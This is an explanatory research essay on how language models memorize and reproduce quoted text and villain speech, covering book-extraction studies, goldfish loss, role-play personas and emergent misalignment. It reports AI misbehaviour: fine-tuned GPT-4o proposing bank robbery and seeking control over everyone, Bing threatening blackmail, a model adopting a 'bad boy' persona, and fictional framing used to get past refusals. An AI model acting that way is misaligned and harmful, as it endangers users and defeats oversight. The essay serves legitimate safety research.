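Newer and larger models show how much text can be recalled. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles on which several of the models had trained. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

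They slid a 100-token window through each book, moving forward ten characters at a time. For each window, they computed the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted those last 50 tokens as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical token probability of about 0.87. A book's score is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

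Most of the models recalled almost nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, effectively all of *1984* and 49.1% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 3.9% and 5.8% on *The Alchemist*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, every model scored below 0.4%. The Harry Potter result doesn't depend on the lenient threshold, since 43% of that book lay in suffixes that the model would reproduce at least half the time.

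Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from a single starting prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They used each new stretch of output as the next prompt, adding only a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. The output was nearly identical to the book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They warn that this is an extreme case and that most of the books they studied could not be extracted this way.

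Novels are the clearest evidence that a model can reproduce text word for word even when nobody asserted it. With 96.3% of *Harry Potter* covered, the villain's lines are almost certainly included. The copy of *1984* in Books3 also has an editor's foreword and an appendix, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized neither, probably because the novel's text appears in many places and the editor's in few. If so, a model trained on a scholarly edition of a hateful book could likewise memorize the famous text but not the notes around it.

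Exact matching also understates the problem, because a tirade with two words changed is still the same tirade, though the difference may matter to lawyers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts continuations that differ from the original by no more than five edits. For one passage, the exact text had a probability of zero, while the near-copies together had a probability of 0.863. Larger Llama 2 models were generally at higher risk, and the models reproduced *The Great Gatsby* far more than *Orlando*.

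### Sentences learned from people quoting them

Books3 contains novels in full, so recall of them shows recall of fiction, not of quotations. The closest thing to a test of quotation is a control in which Cooper and colleagues applied Llama models to books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, only the copyright notice and some popular quotes had suffixes with a probability of at least one in a quadrillion.

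The other control used Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 recalled none of Ta-Nehisi Coates's own prose from his book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It did recall text in four small areas of the book, which included passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Both are all over the Internet, but the Bible is available there in full, and perhaps the speech is too, so this result doesn't show whether Phi 4 learned the passages from quotations or from the full texts.

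Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a better example. The seven largest models all recalled the same passages in two regions of the novel. Both regions contain famous lines, which Cooper and colleagues confirmed appear on many websites. Three of those models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, recalled little else of the book. Cooper and colleagues suggest that models with this pattern may never have trained on the whole novel and may have picked up the passages from other sources. If so, those models learned Morrison's sentences from people quoting them, and can still reproduce 50 tokens at a stretch. A model could learn a demagogue's best-known paragraph in the same way, without ever seeing his collected speeches. This explanation remains an inference, because the companies haven't published their training data.

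### The slogan in thousands of reports

A slogan reprinted in thousands of news reports is short and often repeated, and both properties favour recall. But two differences from the tests complicate the comparison.

In the tests, the prefix recurred along with the suffix, but reporters write their own lead-ins, so the slogan follows thousands of slightly different sentences in the training data. This probably makes it easier for a user to elicit. A model that learned the slogan with only one lead-in might need that wording in the prompt, whereas one that learned it with many should also produce it after a new lead-in.

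The other difference is that crowds chant many things, and the same lead-in can precede any of them. Carlini and colleagues saw something like this with sequences that appeared 100 times. The model reproduced the expected continuation in 15.8% of cases, but in 32.6% its output, together with the prefix, occurred somewhere in the training data. A test that looked only for the expected continuation would therefore have missed about half of the successful recalls. Similarly, a user who writes a rally scene and asks for the chant may get a real slogan other than [SLOGAN], which a test that searches only for [SLOGAN] would count as failed recall.

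Deduplication doesn't help much here. Carlini and colleagues examined a model trained on data with every repeated 50-token string removed. Recall fell from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, but deduplication made no difference for those that appeared more than about 100 times. They suspect that near-duplicates slipped through. A four-token slogan quoted in differently worded articles would pass such a filter, because the 50-token strings containing it could all be different. A filter that did catch it would have to delete the slogan from news reports, which defeats the purpose of keeping the reports.

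### The speech quoted once

A model is less likely to memorize a speech if only one history book quotes it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that text inserted once into the training data is rarely memorized, at least by models of the size they tested. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, 94% of memorized sequences had occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or 20 or more times in a training set of 100 million. The paper raises the question of whether a model can memorize a sequence it has seen only once.

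Even if the model memorized the speech, a user would need a good prompt to extract it. Extraction from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Someone who can type the 800 tokens that precede the quotation in a history book presumably has the book, and so already has the quotation. The danger is greater when a person knows only the opening words of a long speech and the model supplies the rest, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*. But for that, the model must be nearly certain of every token, and only heavy repetition in the training data seems to make it so.

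So a model is fairly unlikely to recall an obscure speech word for word. But these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Each new generation of Llama models recalled more of particular books than similarly sized models from the generation before, so a threshold of a few dozen repetitions may not hold for models people use now.

### When knowledge is tied to the form of the text

Better evidence for protection comes from experiments in which a model memorized its training text perfectly but could do almost nothing else with it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in a fixed order. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half.

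With a single biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy when given the biography up to that point, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people correctly. It reached 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, so its average on the other facts was even lower than 9.7%. A larger model, more passes over the data and many fine-tuning settings did not fix the problem.

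To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal states at different points in the biography. The classifier was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where it was nearly 100% accurate. The model had apparently learned that a person with this birthday, this home town and this university works for this company. It hadn't linked the employer to the person's name, so it couldn't recall the employer from the name alone.

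The *reversal curse* is a narrower failure of the same sort. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in which a description preceded a name, such as "The composer of this piece is this person". They wrote each fact in 30 ways, always in the same order. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. When facts were learned with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one after the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem appears even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare and may occur in only one order.

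If harmful content behaved like these biographies, a developer could hope that a model would repeat a slogan it learned from news reports only when writing similar reports. The slogan might not appear when a user asked for political advice or for a list of things extremists say, because those prompts would not resemble the reports.

### What happens when the prompt repeats the training form

The same experiments show the limits of this protection. Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed on questions but was right more than 99% of the time when the prompt was the biography itself. Berglund and colleagues' model failed only when the order of a fact changed, and in the original order it could answer even questions whose wording it had never seen. A frame that matches the original passage therefore prompts the model in a form that lets it recall the content.

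The word order of a quotation also helps the user. In *The speaker shouted, "[SLOGAN]"*, the speaker comes before the slogan, so a prompt that names the speaker and opens a quotation follows the order the model learned. Asking who coined the slogan reverses that order and may well fail. Novelists often put the attribution after the line, as in *"[SLOGAN]", roared the captain*, so a prompt that starts with the captain's roar is in the wrong order. A prompt built from the paragraphs leading up to his line is still in the right order. The reversal curse can therefore determine which part of the frame a user has to write, but some text always precedes the slogan, and the model has learned to associate the slogan with that text.

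Variety in the training text also weakens the protection outside the frame. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Varying some people's biographies also made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one biography each. Developers want this effect, and Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important training text in several ways to get it. Text about famous propaganda already varies in this way, because journalists, historians, bloggers and encyclopedia editors all describe it in their own words.

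*FictionalQA* provides similar evidence. Its researchers wrote up invented events both as structured fact sheets and as documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. Models trained on the fact sheets fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on varied documents improved most. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer fact sheets and the models went over them many more times. The researchers also call the gains "leaky", because scores rose almost as much on questions about events the model had never trained on. Besides the particular facts, the model had evidently learned what such invented events are generally like. This makes it harder to measure how well a model learned the facts. Similar learning from slogans would be a concern, because a general sense of what such slogans are like is what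 a model needs to produce new ones.

A model's knowledge is therefore most closely tied to the form in which it was learned when the content is rare and always appears in that form. This lowers the rate at which the model recites the content without a fictional or quoted frame, but not the rate with one. When content is widely quoted, the tie is weak and does little to limit recall even without a frame.

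### Goldfish loss

If the loss on quoted words is what makes recall possible, a developer can leave some of the words out of it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, do this with what they call the goldfish loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other token, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens not skipped. The method usually skips one token in four. Skipped tokens stay in the context, so the model still processes the whole passage, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

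If the method skipped different tokens in each copy of a passage, the model would eventually learn all of them. The method therefore runs the preceding 13 tokens through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly arbitrary number, and skips the next token if the number is small enough. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same choice, even when a syndicated article appears on different websites with different headers.

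Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a setup that strongly encourages memorization. The model memorized 84 of the articles when trained with the ordinary loss and none when trained with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic run, 2,000 articles appeared 50 times each among 20 billion tokens, and models trained with the goldfish loss scored about the same on recall as a model that had never seen the articles.

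Later work has extended this to larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found recall near the level of unseen text for models of 70 and 405 billion weights. Recall rose slightly in the larger model, which had probably memorized the skipped tokens during earlier training with the ordinary loss. *Apertus* (2025) tested models of 8 and 70 billion weights on passages from old books planted in the training data. Both models recalled these passages no better than unrelated books, however often the passages had appeared.

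The method does much less to prevent a model from reciting a slogan, because its effect grows with the length of the text. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95. If one token in three is skipped, the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to about 1%, but the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%. By the same formula, the model would still recite a four-token slogan 93% of the time.

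Even that figure assumes that the method skips the same token in every article, which is untrue for a short quotation. The method chooses whether to skip a token based on the 13 tokens before it, and for all four tokens of the slogan, most of those are the reporter's. Different lead-ins therefore give different results, and across 1,000 differently worded articles each token of the slogan would count in the loss about 750 times. Hans and colleagues warn that near-duplicate passages could leak if the method skips different tokens in each. From the fourteenth token of a long quotation onward, the choice depends only on quoted words, so the protection should hold there.

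The goldfish loss also doesn't stop a model from learning what a passage says. Adding Wikipedia to the training data raised the goldfish models' scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, as much as it raised an ordinary model's. The loss is meant to prevent copying while keeping the knowledge. But a model trained on a hundred quoted speeches, with a quarter of the words left out of the loss, still learns whom the speakers blamed, what they demanded and how they built their sentences, and it can write a new speech from that. The hash function that chooses which words to leave out ignores their meaning, unlike the selective loss of Wang and colleagues.

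## Speaking as a villain or completing a transcript

The easiest way to ask a model for a new hateful speech is to supply a speaker. The user types a villain's name and a colon, or the opening lines of a trial transcript, and the model continues with a new speech of a kind found in its training data. Some models can also recite whole novels word for word, including the villains' lines, but writing a new monologue doesn't require that ability.

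### How a model continues a script

In plays, court records and interviews, the speaker's name comes before the speaker's words. The name helps predict those words, so a model learns in training to give words different probabilities depending on the kind of speaker. Rulings and questions about procedure become more probable after a judge's name, and denials and outbursts after a defendant's. If a prompt ends with the defendant's name and a colon, a base model writes the defendant's words. If nothing stops it, it then writes the prosecutor's name and reply.

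The equation for text from two mixed sources, Reddit and Wikipedia, extends to speakers:

$$P(w) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P_c(w)$$

Here $c$ ranges over the kinds of character the speaker might be. $P(c)$ is the model's estimate for each kind, given the text so far, and $P_c(w)$ is the probability that such a character would say $w$ next. For example, a sea captain might, after one page, have a 20% chance of being a brute and an 80% chance of being gruff but decent. If he then says something menacing that a brute would be eight times as likely to say as a decent man, the chance that he is a brute rises to 67% by Bayes' rule, and another such line raises it to 94%. The lines have the same effect whether the user typed them or the model produced them by chance, since every later word depends on them.

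*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot's assistant as a character in a script, as Anthropic's later essay does. A hidden text at the top describes the character, and the user writes half of the dialogue that follows. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh that short description, so a user can draw the model into playing a different character, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it loved him. The paper connects such episodes to familiar plots, such as the rejected lover and the rogue machine of science fiction.

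"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and finally names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a user who dislikes the ship's captain a model is playing can regenerate the reply and get a different captain.

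The characters come from the training data, which Shanahan and colleagues say includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. In nearly all of these genres, writers quote or invent hateful speakers without endorsing them. A developer who removed every propaganda pamphlet but kept these genres would remove very few of the villains. This argument is based on how models are trained, and Shanahan and colleagues report no experiments.

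A later experiment tested whether a model must have read about a character to play him. For *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations and of 102 characters they had newly invented with the help of language models. Five open assistant models played both groups. In single-turn interviews scored out of 5, the models scored at most 0.07 higher when playing the known characters. In longer scenes with several characters, all five scored slightly higher when playing the invented ones, though the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Given detailed profiles (about 600 words on average), the models played unfamiliar characters about as well as famous ones. Whether a particular villain's lines were in the training data therefore matters little for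 producing that kind of speech, since a user can describe a new villain.

### A toxic character inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe something like a stock villain in the internal workings of GPT-4o. They found it while studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank.

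To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activation $x$. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild $x$ from a large stock of fixed directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

(This omits a constant term.) Each direction with its strength $f_i$ is called a feature, and a feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could fire on any one token. It learned them from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, on text from GPT-4o's training data.

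Wang and colleagues then narrowed the features down:

1. They ran 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, through GPT-4o and through nine versions fine-tuned on insecure code or plainly wrong advice. They ranked the features by how much more strongly they fired after fine-tuning and kept 1,000 near the top.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. Steering means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha d_i$, and then letting the model answer as usual. The 40 features that produced the most malicious answers went through.
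3. Strong steering turns a model's output into gibberish. So for each of the 40 they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation size and took the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features stood out at those strengths.
4. They read the passages on which each of the ten fired most strongly, in a public collection of web pages and in a million real chatbot conversations, and gave each feature a label.

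The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona". On web pages, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm, including one that fires on sarcasm in reported speech and one that fires on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Three more have labels that refer to fiction or narration. Going by these labels, six of the ten features that best control GPT-4o's misbehaviour respond most to stories or to text in which someone other than the author is speaking.

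Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer ordinary questions like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everybody's lives. The prompts didn't set a scene or name a villain, so the assistant itself was speaking this way. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature made illegal suggestions more common without making the model less accurate, while the feature for sarcasm in reported speech could cause factual errors.

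Wang and colleagues think that the model learns many characters in its first training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. In one check that supports this, they steered the original model toward the toxic persona, and its loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening an existing character was therefore an easy way for the model to fit the new data, and it strengthened that character's other habits too. Another hint came from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. After training that rewarded insecure code, it sometimes referred in those steps to playing a "bad boy" persona.

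The effect was easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code cut the share of malicious answers from about 15% to 0.1%. After training on a similar amount of correct health advice, 0.5% of answers were malicious, but the toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original model. A model can apparently pass a behavioural test without fully losing the character.

### Where the feature came from

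The feature for GPT-4o's villain persona fires most strongly on quotations, but this doesn't prove that the model learned the persona only, or even mainly, from them. It therefore doesn't show that mention-only exposure is enough to create such a persona.

A list of a feature's strongest examples shows only the extreme end of a distribution. The toxic persona feature may also fire, a little less strongly, on thousands of sincere rants that would not appear in the list. The list also depends on the collection searched. Wang and colleagues searched public web text, not the data on which GPT-4o or the autoencoder had trained. If that text contains little sincere hate speech, quotations will rank highest because there are few sincere examples to outrank them.

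The printed examples are also more mixed than the label suggests. Two are pure mentions. One of these is a transcript, with names and colons, in which two Second World War airmen joke about attacking houses, and the other is a news report on a prize for sexist remarks, which quotes a slogan that some students had printed on merchandise. The third example is a mock-patriotic history of Texas whose author is ironic in his own voice and quotes nobody. In all these passages the feature often peaks on words that aren't obviously toxic, so it seems to track the character of a long stretch of text.

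To show where the villain feature came from, we would need to train two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the same data without the pamphlets, and look for the feature in both. I would guess that both have it, because villains are common in novels and newspapers.

The study establishes only that, in GPT-4o, the speech of quoted villains and the assistant's own misbehaviour share a direction, so the model doesn't fully separate what its characters say from what it says as itself.

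### Eight toxic characters who don't match

In the more recent *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) dispute that a villain character explains emergent misalignment. They reasoned that if fine-tuning on insecure code merely selects a dark character, asking the original model to play one should give similar results. They compared the two using a 30-item psychological questionnaire, rated from 0 to 5, that measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The average ratings for these five values make up a profile.

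GPT-5.4 wrote eight one-sentence toxic personas for the test, including a xenophobic radio host, a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult leader's lieutenant. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3 answered the questionnaire as each persona. In character, the models gave low scores to care and fairness, even where loyalty, authority or purity reached the maximum. The versions fine-tuned on insecure code kept care and fairness high and raised the other scores, a profile that none of the eight personas reproduced.

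Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When GPT-4o answered as 100 ordinary personas, 19% of its ratings were at the ends of the scale. After it was trained on insecure code, 73% were, and its answers to repeated questions varied more. In Qwen3, the activations for different personas also spread over fewer dimensions. This drop in dimensions was about 7 percentage points larger at the final layer than after training on secure code, but the difference averaged only half a point across all 94 layers.

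This counts against the simplest version of the OpenAI account, in which the fine-tuned model is just playing a thug, but much of the account could still be right. A questionnaire profile doesn't measure harmful output, and a malicious character could well claim to value kindness. All eight personas are brutal and earnest, whereas several of the strongest features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm. Harmless fine-tuning also did part of the damage, since training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Costa and Vicente themselves say that a shift toward a dark character and a loss of distinctness can occur together.

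The dispute is about why the effects of bad fine-tuning spread. It has little bearing on what a prompt can do, where the study's results fit the role-play account. A one-sentence description in the prompt moved three assistant models well away from their usual answers on care and fairness.

### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, tested how well language models sustain a villain through a scene, which is harder than answering a questionnaire in character. They drew on an existing collection of scenes from books and had a language model sort the characters into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The test set has 200 characters at each level.

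Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and left it to continue. Language models then judged the result for fidelity, meaning how consistently the words, actions and thoughts fit the character. They gave every inconsistency a penalty from 1 to 5, and the score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

$D$ is the sum of the penalties, $D_m$ is the largest penalty, and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The $T$ term adjusts for the greater room for error in long scenes. A character who speaks six times and has penalties of 3 and 2 scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

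Fidelity fell as the characters got worse:

| Prompt | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, all models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| "You are playing the role of" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| "You are the character of" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |

The last two rows compare third-person wording, which keeps the actor separate from the part, with first-person wording, which doesn't. The fall is almost the same, 0.59 against 0.52. Explicitly calling the speech a performance therefore made very little difference, perhaps because the profile and the scene already make it obvious.

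A fall of 0.59 is real but modest. Under the formula, it equals a little over one extra penalty point per character, or one more minor slip. The models still played the villains, but less well.

The result also holds for somewhat newer models. Jun and colleagues divided their 211 characters almost evenly into moral and immoral ones, and all five of their models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OLMo 3.1, played the immoral ones worse. The gap was 0.20 to 0.35 points in interviews and about 6 to 9 points in the longer scenes. In those scenes, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 44.8 for moral casts and 35.6 for immoral ones. Rewriting a moral character's profile to make it immoral lowered the score sharply, so the gap depends on the character's morals and not some other trait. However, all these models date from 2025, and newer assistants may play immoral characters better or refuse more.

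### Protection or weaker acting

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful, makes it hard for them to play deceitful and selfish characters. They cite two Claude models known for strict safety training, which ranked 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation. But they judged strictness by reputation rather than measuring it, and the two lowest-ranked models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, not Claude models.

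The scores for individual traits fit the explanation only loosely. Negative traits had larger average penalties than positive ones, 3.41 against 3.16. But among the villains, those described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.39 for the manipulative and 3.33 for the cruel. Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so their average is uncertain, but safety training does not discourage loyalty. Their penalty may be larger because villains who combine loyalty with malice are harder to write.

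Models may also play villains worse because they have had less chance to learn them. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, and they may be similarly rare in fiction generally. But rarity can't explain the largest drop in performance, which comes between flawed heroes and egoists. Egoists make up 27.5% of the collection, more than the paragons' 23.6%, yet models played them much worse.

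The best evidence that later training weakens villains comes from Jun and colleagues, who scored role-play before and after the alignment stage that follows supervised fine-tuning. Fidelity fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters but rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, for moral ones. Before alignment, the difference in fidelity between the two groups was not statistically significant. So alignment does seem to weaken villains specifically. However, immoral characters already scored lower on other measures before alignment, and the quality of their stories improved afterwards, from 26.7 to 40.0.

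A villain can be less convincing without being safer. In one scene that Yi and colleagues describe, two ancient, scheming rulers meet outside a tower. The top-ranked model, GLM-4.6, wrote a tense exchange of hints and lost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, with open insults and threats of violence, and lost 16 because the judges thought shouting was out of character for schemers. If the scenes were ranked by hostile language, Claude's would probably come first.

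A model can also play a villain well without producing harmful speech, since a convincing tyrant may threaten only an imaginary kingdom. The interview test that Jun and colleagues used includes "toxicity control" among its five criteria, so a villain may lose points there for being toxic. Neither benchmark reports how often the output would be harmful outside the story, so neither gives a framed rate. A proper test would give the same villain prompts to a base model and its assistant version, and have judges score harm separately from acting.

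*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that giving models negative personas can significantly increase toxic output, while positive personas give only limited protection. People have also used fictional settings to get assistant models to write things they would otherwise refuse. Depending on the developer's rules for fiction, some of what a villain says in a story is speech the developer meant to allow.

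When assistant training does make a model worse at playing villains, it seems to suppress the ability without removing it. Jun and colleagues significantly narrowed the gap in scores between moral and immoral characters without retraining the model or lowering the moral characters' scores. They changed only how the software chooses each token, amplifying signals from the character's profile that training had damped. Anyone who can download a model's weights can change that step, so weaker acting offers little protection in open models, whatever protection it offers in a company's own product.

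## What mention-only exposure changes when the prompt supplies no frame

The strongest argument for mention-only exposure is its effect on ordinary prompts. In the idealized worked case, removing the pamphlets cut the unframed probability from 5% to 0. Most people who use a model never write a scene at a rally, so if real models behaved this way, a developer would have a good reason to remove the pamphlets.

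Whether real models behave this way depends on conditioning and leakage. Conditioning means that the model has learned to produce the content more often with the frame than without it. Leakage means that the content appears on ordinary prompts more often than it would if the model had never been trained on it. A model can show both. Suppose a model never trained on hateful slogans produces one on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, while a model trained only on mentions of them produces one on 30% of framed prompts and 3% of ordinary ones. The second model shows conditioning, because the frame makes a slogan ten times as likely. It also shows leakage, because it produces slogans on ordinary prompts at thirty times the rate of the first.

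### The missing experiment

A direct test would train three models, one on a set of harmful passages presented as pamphlets, one on the same passages quoted in reports, and one on neither. Each passage would have to appear equally often in both forms, because repetition alone raises recall. Each model would get prompts with and without a matching frame. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for harmful speech.

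The closest experiment uses computer code. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model on code with security holes. Some training sets presented the code as correct, and others wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the models for ordinary functions, such as database queries and file operations, with no warning in the prompt.

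| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with the warning label |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code inside warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the security holes, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The 76.7% rate comes from prompts with no frame, and it is almost as high as the rate after direct training. Taken at face value, this result means the warnings had almost no effect.

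The last column complicates this reading. Every output from the model trained on warnings carried the warning label, including the 23.3% that had no insecure code to warn about. The model had not learned which code deserves a warning. It had learned to write the frame itself. On an ordinary prompt, content can therefore arrive in two ways:

$$p(\text{content}) = p(\text{frame})\,p(\text{content} \mid \text{frame}) + p(\text{no frame})\,p(\text{content} \mid \text{no frame})$$

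In Enkhbayar's test, the model wrote the frame with probability 1, so the term for output without a frame contributed nothing. The result is informative about models that open frames unprompted, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the content appears without a frame.

When the prompt supplies no frame, a language model will probably still write one itself sometimes. The training loss counts the reporter's words as well as the quoted ones, so the model learns both to write "the speaker shouted" and to complete it. If a model quoted a demagogue in 5% of its answers about immigration, and the slogan followed in a fifth of those, the slogan would appear in 1% of answers, as a quotation and perhaps with a rebuttal. This framing hardly helps with harmful code, which runs the same with or without a warning comment.

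The numbers are also uncertain. All six rates of insecure code are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few, the true gap between direct and warning-framed training could be more than 20 points, although the measured gap was 6.7. The rates for prose (33.3%) and passing references (23.3%) could both differ from the original model's 16.7% by chance. In a separate test of system prompts, telling the model that security doesn't matter raised its insecure output from 7% to 20%, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 76.7%. Enkhbayar is the only author, the model is tiny by present standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the work.

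Enkhbayar also used a sparse autoencoder to examine a different small model, Gemma 2 2B. One feature linked to code execution had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without the warning, and below 20 when it wrote safe code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents warning about something and doing it as the same operation. But a feature that responds to a type of code ought to fire on that code however it is labeled, much as the villain feature in GPT-4o fired on both quoted speech and the assistant's own speech.

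### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Base models produce some harmful text when nobody asks for it. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues drew attention to this with RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues text openings, many of them harmless, with toxic text. Chang and Bergen note that a slight change in a prompt's wording can lead to offensive output, among other things.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, measured how much toxic text a model produces without a prompt. They trained a model with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens of general text, generated 4,096 short samples with it, and scored each with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The average score was 0.0141. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, about one sample in 70 would be toxic.

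Figures like this can't show how much toxic output comes from mentions, because the training data also contained plenty of sincere abuse. On prompts with no particular subject, the unframed rate was already small, so removing that abuse could lower it by only a small amount, even if it fell to zero. The gain could be larger on prompts about immigration or religion, where a model trained on pamphlets has more relevant material to draw on.

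### Marks for good and bad text

Korbak and colleagues wanted what a developer hopes to get from mention-only exposure, a model that learns from undesirable text without imitating it. They had the classifier score every sentence in the training data, and put one of two control tokens in front of it, a mark for good text or a mark for bad text. To generate text, they started the model off with the good mark. The average toxicity score fell to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the figure for standard training. (Maini and colleagues later tagged unsafe text in a related way.)

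So a model can learn to condition its output on a mark, and learn this well. Quotation is a much weaker mark, though, because writers signal it in many ways and often not at all, while the classifier marked every sentence by the same rule. The classifier also marked sentences by their content, regardless of who was speaking, so a slur in a court report probably got the same mark as a slur in a rant.

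The comparison is weakest at generation. The score of 0.0011 comes from samples that began with the good mark, which a developer can put in front of everything a model writes. No equivalent mark indicates that nobody is being quoted. An ordinary prompt lacks a quotation frame, and the model has to infer from that absence that harmful words don't belong.

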